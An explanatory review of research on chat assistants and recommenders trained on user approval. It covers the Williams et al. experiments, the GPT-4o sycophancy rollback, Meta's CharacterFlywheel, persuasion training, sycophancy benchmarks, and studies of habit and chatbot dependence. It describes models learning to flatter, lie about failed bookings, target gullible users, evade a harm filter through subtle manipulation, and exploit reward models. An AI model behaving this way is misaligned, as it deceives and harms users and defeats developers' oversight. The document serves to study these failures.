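A chat assistant can learn to game feedback even if it is trained only on immediate rewards. Suppose users ask an assistant to assess business plans that have a serious flaw. In this invented example, a reply that points out the flaw gets a thumbs-up from 40% of users and a thumbs-down from 30%, while a reply that praises the plan gets 60% and 10%. If a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, criticism gets an average reward of 0.1 and praise gets 0.5. Users rate the reply straight away and don't change the rating if the business fails a year later, so praise has the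 higher expected reward whatever discount factor the designers choose, including γ = 0.

The assistant doesn't have to change these people, because praise appeals to a hope they already had. In the booking case, it does give the customer a false belief, but that belief only has to last until she rates the conversation. Myopic training leaves both incentives in place.

### An experiment with simulated users

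*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of how manipulative a chat assistant can become when it is trained on users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies.

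In each round of training, the assistant answered opening messages from a pool of about 128,000 written by another model. The simulated users gave feedback, and the researchers marked especially good conversations with a thumbs-up and especially bad ones with a thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The researchers chose this algorithm because it can learn from separate ratings, which are what companies get from users, and doesn't need comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. They repeated these rounds with the updated assistant until the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

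The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and covered four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Report success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
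| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Nobody instructed the assistant to do any of this. Before training, it behaved well in most settings, although it was already rather agreeable about politics and sometimes gave bad advice. Its replies varied at random, and training made the kinds that pleased users more common. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model.

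The advice setting comes closest to the incentive in the simulated news feeds, because the assistant gained by changing what people did. For example, a user unsure about trying a drug would take it, enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than with one or two steps. The experiment therefore shows that harm can arise with a short horizon, but not whether a long one would make it worse.

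### Singling out vulnerable users

In a real service, many people who ask for help with a drug habit would rate honest advice highly, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval, and the rest rewarded good advice. Background information in the opening messages described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

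When only 2% of the users were gameable, the assistant still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. The same trained model gave opposite replies to two openings that differed only in the person's character traits. The model could also learn to target users whose descriptions didn't call them gullible, provided that other differences in background let it tell the groups apart.

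The arithmetic of the reward explains this result. Among 1,000 users, encouraging everyone would please 20 and displease 980, while giving everyone good advice would do the reverse. Only a policy that treats the two groups differently wins approval from all 1,000. Such a policy is also hard to notice. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none that involved a gameable user.

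Standard tests missed much of the problem. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the one trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from it.

A human annotator is harder to target in this way than a user. The model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. A user's messages give it information about that user, and a memory feature can provide more.

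### Safety data and a filter

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them could have thought the problem was gone.

The other remedy was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and reject those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles, one that graded harm from 1 to 5, and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

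The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the assistant learned from the borderline ones that remained and produced worse replies. In the advice and booking settings, the filter missed many harmful replies because they were subtle. It did stop the assistant from falsely reporting that a booking had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to talk customers out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Customers would eventually discover a missing ticket, but they might never suspect the remark about the weather.

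The researchers also had one trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". This doesn't establish that the model intended to manipulate, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But it suggests that developers can't rely on a model's own explanation to reveal the problem.

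### The objection that the users were not real

The obvious objection is that the users were language models following the researchers' instructions about what to reward. It is not very surprising that training produces encouragement to steal if a simulated user rates it highly.

Williams and colleagues respond that their result needs only a small minority of users who sometimes reward bad replies, and there are ordinary reasons to expect one. People like to hear that they are right, they rate a reply before they see its consequences, and they can't see everything an assistant does for them. Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and, in settings such as therapy, hard to justify ethically. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found in experiments with human evaluators that training on approval can teach a model to make its wrong answers to factual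 and coding questions more convincing.

This reply is persuasive for the booking setting, where everyone has the same blind spot, but weaker for the 2% result. A simulated minority responds consistently and leaves clear clues in its messages. Real ratings are noisier and might hide a signal from so few people. The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a vulnerable group when the feedback is clean. Finding out how often this would happen with real feedback requires studying deployed products.

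### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case that Bloomberg reported, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and it provided them.

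OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains each update with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

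Adding a new signal can make training favour flattery even if the main signal is unchanged. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. The honest reply has the higher total as long as ratings make up less than about 29% of the weight. Above that, the flattering reply has the higher total, and training begins to favour it. OpenAI has not published the weights it uses.

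OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. Automated tests of ability and behaviour gave generally good results. Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results from the automated and A/B tests, and it released the update.

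The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The new reward had trained the model to win this same kind of approval, so a flattering model would probably pass.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about a day.

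OpenAI then promised several changes to its process, though it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. Behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI would also make sycophancy tests part of the release process, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

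In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Training for long-term satisfaction could help if people come to resent empty praise, but it would also restore the system's incentive to change what satisfies them.

This episode is the best public evidence that feedback gaming has affected a major product, because the evidence comes from the company responsible and reflects badly on that company. But it doesn't isolate the cause, since OpenAI published no comparison with the same update trained without the new reward. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

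### Meta's character chatbots

Meta has described a longer effort in much more detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by spring 2025. Meta explicitly aimed to increase engagement, whereas OpenAI presents ChatGPT's flattery as an accident.

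The team could measure engagement only after release, so it needed a substitute to train on. Annotators chose the more engaging reply in each pair, and the team trained its main reward model on their choices. It trained other models on users' behaviour to predict, for instance, whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. After each release, the team collected new conversations, updated the reward models and trained the next version. Its reinforcement learning optimised one reply at a time, treating the conversation so far as fixed.

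Each new version then went through a seven-day A/B test against the one it would replace. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of days on which people used the characters. *Engagement depth* is the total activity, such as messages sent, per person who used them at all. The table shows the change in each measure and how often the reward models preferred the new version's replies to the old one's, on conversations from internal testers and from users.

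| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on internal conversations | Preferred on users' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
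| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Breadth and depth each rose in seven of the eight tests, though a few of the increases were within the margin of error. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. These gains are much larger than the fractions of a percent that Kuaishou and Pinterest reported for their feeds, but they concern one feature rather than a whole app. Depth excludes anyone who didn't use the characters during the test, so a version that attracts more occasional users can lower depth without making anyone less active.

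Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gains, because the versions also differed in other ways. For example, letting the characters send pictures unprompted helped raise breadth in version 10. Two narrower tests show that the details of the reinforcement learning also mattered. Training on conversations with the latest version instead of older versions raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Using group-relative optimisation, the algorithm described earlier, instead of a method that learns only from pairs of replies raised breadth by 1.52%.

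### Version 12 and the trouble with thumbs-up

On users' conversations, the reward model rated version 12's replies as better 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version, but breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on, and strong optimisation pushes a chatbot towards unfamiliar replies that it wrongly scores highly.

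The warning was the share on internal conversations, which fell to 43.7%. The team now treats a wide gap between the shares on internal and users' conversations as a danger sign, and recommends keeping both below 65%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions stayed within this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on users' conversations and had the largest gain in breadth. The gap may therefore be a more useful warning than the 65% limit, though a single failure is little evidence for either rule.

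A chatbot that scores well on the reward model but bores people hurts the company as well as the user, so the company has every reason to correct it. A/B tests will catch this failure, but they won't catch a chatbot that pleases people at their own expense. The GPT-4o update was a failure of this second kind, since its first users liked the result.

Nie and colleagues also considered training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings and other user signals, but decided against it, partly because of version 12 and partly because they found several biases in the signals. People seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, saving it for the final answer, so a model trained to predict the ratings scored long answers above useful questions. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to score flattery highly.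 Nie and colleagues compare this with the problem in ChatGPT.

Other biases had less to do with flattery. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict a rating from the topic alone. It also gave too much weight to how happy the person had seemed earlier. Real thumbs-up data is evidently messier than the feedback from Williams and colleagues' simulated users, and some of its biases push a chatbot towards flattery on their own.

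Meta still used the signals in a weaker form. For a given user message, the system generated several candidate replies, ranked them partly by the predicted chance of a thumbs-up or a continued conversation, and trained the next version to imitate the highest-ranked ones. This limits how far training can optimise the chatbot for the signals, since it can only copy replies that an existing model already produces. Training still pushes the chatbot somewhat towards replies that users approve of, and the A/B tests add to this pressure by favouring versions that people use more.

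A style can also spread without being rewarded, so an unwanted habit in a trained model does not prove that the reward encouraged it. In one experiment, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that they could not affect a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the earlier messages in each conversation.

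Nie and colleagues describe the characters as offering entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they report no measure of users' welfare, such as whether people felt less lonely, slept less or regretted the time they spent. Their results cover engagement, safety rules, how well characters followed their instructions, general ability and style. Sycophancy isn't among the main qualities they list for monitoring. They count a more positive tone and less "preachy" language as improvements, and for many users these probably are, but a chatbot that never questions someone's account of a quarrel would also score well on both. A 19.4% rise in activity could mean that users found the characters better company or that they formed a habit they would like to break, and the paper's results don't show which.

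### Competing for an audience

Companies also use language models to write advertisements, campaign messages and posts, where approval comes from an audience rather than the model's user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training on this approval makes the messages less honest. "Moloch" is an essay's name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social-media posts. Each model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote two messages about it. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different personalities, read both messages and chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the winning message and the reasoning it had written beforehand. This method, called *rejection fine-tuning*, resembles reinforcement learning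 because it makes successful outputs more likely, but it has no reward model and doesn't record how much better the winner was. In a second version, called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

GPT-4o then checked messages from the trained and untrained models against the source material for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

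| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Type of false content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
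| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78. The exception was Llama on social media, whose posts became more popular and more accurate. Populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased for both models.

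El and Zou's headline figures make the trade-off look neater than it was, because the sales and election figures each combine results from different trained models. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from text feedback. In the election figures, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen. Only the social-media figures describe a single trained model, whose engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation rose by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. The rise in disinformation was from a low base, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

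The simulated audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them against the source, so a false detail could win approval without penalty, as in the booking setting. Real customers can read reviews, return a product or complain to a regulator, which might discourage some of these falsehoods. El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the pitches had become more persuasive to people, but not that the false claims were the reason.

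Training on a live audience is already possible on a small scale. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, describe a prototype that uses engagement on the social network Bluesky to learn to write posts. They did not test whether its posts became less honest.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways, so a single figure can mislead. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes three common measures. The first, *regressive sycophancy*, is how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The second is how often it echoes the user's opinion on matters such as politics or philosophy. The third, *social sycophancy*, is excessive protection of the user's self-image, as when an assistant tells someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong.

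The wording of a test also affects how sycophantic a model appears. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), earlier researchers found that asking "are you sure?" changed a model's answer in 46% of cases, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Others found that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. Many of these tests also use automated judges whose scores often haven't been checked against human opinion.

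Sycophancy does not seem to be fading in newer models. A Russian news report from November 2026, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a study in which two Stanford researchers repeated tests for 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks, including inventing references, had practically vanished from the newer models, but three had become stronger, including sycophancy.

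Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, offer the most careful recent measurement of sycophancy. They count only *inappropriate agreement*, such as endorsing a false claim or failing to correct it, because a model should agree with a user who is right. Their test has 3,298 messages from invented users, and an automated grader marks the replies. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of the examples they checked.

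Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed something about a person also raised inappropriate agreement, even when that person was not the current user. Long analytical text with no personal details slightly lowered it. Information about people seems to make models more agreeable without further training, which fits OpenAI's remark that memory can worsen sycophancy.

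The researchers also examined whether people reward agreement by comparing how agreeable the chosen and rejected replies were in three public datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer, the chosen reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

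This weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people always prefer flattery. But for moral or personal claims that were wrong, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's public voters are more like the users who press a thumbs-up button than Community Alignment's recruited annotators are. The two datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so these results don't prove that voting as a user causes the difference.

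Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead an automated judge to favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model with judges instructed to either emphasise or suppress each value. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the models trained with judges that emphasised the values showed 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than the others. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values they expected to increase agreement. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

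These tests don't measure how sycophancy affects people. Lee's Korean essay *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026) describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models real requests for advice. Human respondents approved of the writer's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models approved 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 online forum stories in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

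The study also included experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet they trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more eager to use it again. If they do return, a company that trains its assistant on return visits instead of thumbs-up ratings will still reward flattery.

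## Habit, compulsive use and emotional dependence

Some people return to an app because they enjoy it, some open it without thinking, and others open it despite having decided to stay off it. A system trained to increase return visits receives the same reward in all three cases. Psychologists and economists have developed ways to distinguish them, first for social media and more recently for chatbots.

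### What the terms mean

In psychology, a *habit* is a response that a cue triggers automatically, such as reaching for the phone at a bus stop. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rewarding action, repeated often enough, becomes automatic and then persists even when it conflicts with the person's goals. Economists use the broader term *habit formation* for any case in which using something now increases later use.

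*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) defines addiction as the combination of habit formation and self-control problems. A *self-control problem* is a gap between plans and behaviour, as when someone intends to use an app less next week but gives in when the week comes. Giving in raises use today, and habit formation makes some of that increase persist.

*Compulsive use* is use that continues against the person's own wish to use less. Clinicians generally require more than this to call it addiction. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, includes gambling disorder, in which people keep gambling despite harmful consequences and have difficulty stopping. Neither the DSM-5 nor its international counterpart, the ICD-11, defines social media addiction as a disorder, and *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes that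 researchers don't agree on a name for it.

Different evidence points to each condition:

| Condition | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Habit | The person keeps responding to the cue after the reward has shrunk |
| Habit formation | A temporary cut in use leaves use lower after the reason for the cut has gone |
| Self-control problem | The person chooses, or even pays for, limits on their own future use |
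| Compulsive use | The person tries to cut down and repeatedly fails |
| Addiction in the clinical sense | Loss of control continues despite harm to health, work or relationships |

Heavy use alone is not evidence of habit, compulsive use or emotional dependence. Someone who watches videos for three hours a day, and would have chosen that amount in advance, has no self-control problem. Habits can also be welcome, such as opening a language app every morning over coffee.

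### Users as reward learners

Psychologists model the user as a learner too. In a Skinner box, a cage in which a rat gets food by pressing a lever, the rat presses faster when food comes more often. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people post on social media in the same way, with likes in place of food.

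The model treats each post as a decision about how long to wait before the next one. Posting again quickly takes more effort, while waiting means missing likes. In a simple version, a wait of τ days requires C/τ in effort and loses R̄τ in missed likes, where R̄ is the average rate of reward. The sum of the two is lowest at τ = √(C/R̄), so someone whose likes arrive at four times the rate should wait half as long. After each post, the person compares the likes received with what they expected and adjusts the next wait.

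Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference. When the estimated reward rate was high, Instagram posts came about 18% closer together, or roughly eight hours.

In logs like these, something else, such as a holiday, could increase both posting and likes. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled the likes that 176 people received while posting memes for 25 minutes. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts when each post got 0–9 likes than when it got 10–19. Adolescents may be more sensitive to likes than adults. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* fitted a model of this kind to Instagram data and found that adolescents had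 a higher learning rate. In an experiment, their mood also fell further when likes dropped.

Reward learning is only part of the explanation. Turner and colleagues compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best one combined reward learning with a habit component, which repeats the person's recent pace of posting however many likes they get. It also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Frequent posters relied more on habit, as the researchers had predicted, but posting frequency accounted for only about 1% of the variation in habit. The researchers found no link between habit and well-being. They inferred habit only from repetition, because Twitter data don't record the cues that might have prompted each post.

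Both models describe posting, whereas a recommender mostly affects what people watch and read. The rewards are likes from other people, which the recommender influences only indirectly, by determining who sees a post. Critics often compare feeds to slot machines, which pay out after an unpredictable number of plays. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms use such a schedule, although likes and comments arrive irregularly. Lindström and colleagues say that their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive.

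### Measuring unwanted use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) first reported the best-known attempt to measure how much use is unwanted, a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so about a fifth of the reduction had lasted.

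To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to decide before temptation arose. 89% used the tool without being paid to, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which a person with no self-control problem would have little reason to do.

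The researchers then used these results to estimate a model of how people decide how long to spend online. The model implies that without self-control problems, which habit formation makes worse, people would spend 31% less time on social media. That is a reduction of about 48 minutes a day, more than twice the reduction from the time limits. One probable reason for the difference is that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems. They consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, so they may have set their limits too high.

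Self-control problems added an average of 48 minutes a day, but less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. Participants were not representative of American adults, and none were under 18. The surveys guided them through setting their limits, and few people use the similar tools already on their phones, so simply offering limits would probably have had less effect. The experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms.

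The evidence for habit formation could also reflect a change in the feed, because recommenders learn from their users. Luo and colleagues explained the lasting rise in use after the sleep-reminder campaign this way, and the reverse could have happened here. Three weeks of lighter use might have left the recommenders with less recent data and made the feeds less appealing for a while. The experiment can't separate this effect from a habit in the user. The evidence for self-control problems is less affected by this uncertainty, since people asked for the limits themselves.

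### Small averages and the dispute over addiction

Even if a third of social media use is unwanted, experiments in which people gave it up for several weeks measured only small gains in well-being. According to Allcott and colleagues' 2026 review, an earlier experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. In an experiment published in 2025, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for five weeks longer than the comparison group improved by about 0.05 standard deviations.

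Paying people to cut their use also improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. The time limits had a smaller effect on well-being, also not significant.

These results give sceptics good reason to resist the word "addiction". Turner and colleagues describe the wider research on well-being effects as inconclusive. Questionnaires can also make ordinary behaviour look like a disorder. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one sign of "moderate addiction", but the signs included checking the phone on waking. Only 19% felt that their smartphone made their life worse. People can also overuse something they value. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States,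 while estimates of the benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

Defenders of the label reply that an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If the whole gain of 0.09 standard deviations came from a tenth of users, each of them would improve by 0.9, which is a large effect. The published averages don't show whether the gains were concentrated in this way or spread thinly. An average gain of 0.09 isn't negligible either, since it is 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy.

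Experiments on individuals can also miss social harms. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and others in which people valued social media when they considered only their own use, but the overall value turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. Some people wish a platform did not exist but stay on it because their friends are there. They would look compulsive on a survey, though they stay because they fear being left out rather than because they lack self-control.

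Allcott and colleagues distinguish between addictive and engaging features, and this distinction matters more for judging a recommender than the choice of label. Both increase use, but a feature is engaging if people would choose it in advance, and addictive if they would rather not have it but use it in the moment. Autoplay could be either, depending on the viewer. This test applies the idea of considered preferences to product design, and a company could run it by asking people on Sunday which features they want for the week.

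Few studies of habit or dependence isolate reinforcement learning from the rest of the product. Studies that use time limits or deactivation reduce contact with friends' messages, autoplay and endless scrolling as well as the ranking. A direct test would randomly assign users of the same app to a long-horizon or a myopic policy, then compare how many in each group want to limit their use. YouTube's test of SlateQ came close to this comparison of policies, but its published results cover engagement and not whether people wanted to watch less.

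### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Chatbots raise less concern about lost time than about *emotional dependence*, in which people come to need a chatbot for comfort or company, possibly at the expense of their relationships with other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, was the first large trial to test this on ChatGPT.

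In a four-week study, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups of about 109 people. The groups differed in the mode of interaction (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

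The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. Each comparison between two of the three modes included about 650 people, so the trial could have missed an effect as small as those in the Facebook experiments. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial also couldn't compare using one with not using one.

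A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to voice, reporting that it was associated with better well-being after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. But the assigned mode may have affected how long people talked. If so, comparing only people with similar usage can undo the benefit of random assignment, because those who talk for an hour by text may differ from those who talk for an hour by voice. The revised paper's result is therefore safer to rely on.

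Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or affectionate language. Most of the users they sampled had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. Because people chose how much to use the chatbot, it may have made heavy users more dependent, or people already struggling may have turned to it more. People who began the trial lonelier also had worse outcomes, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

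### Loneliness as cause and effect

Following the same people over time can help establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, that lonely people seem to turn to AI, which may then make them lonelier. The evidence that lonely people turn to AI is stronger than the evidence that AI makes them lonelier.

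Studies of dedicated companion apps have similar findings and limitations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. However, the 63% who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Another study, which Stanford HAI describes in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users* (2026), found lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions, but these people are also the most likely to be unhappy for other reasons.

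Randomised trials avoid this problem, but their results depend on what the chatbot is compared with and when researchers measure loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), it also relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did.

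A longer comparison was less favourable to chatbots. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-term university students to text a random fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC News's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%. According to the review, the paired students had met briefly beforehand, which may have given the human conversations an advantage.

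These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot could comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely two weeks later. Li's trial also did not find that the chatbot made students lonelier.

### Changing how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

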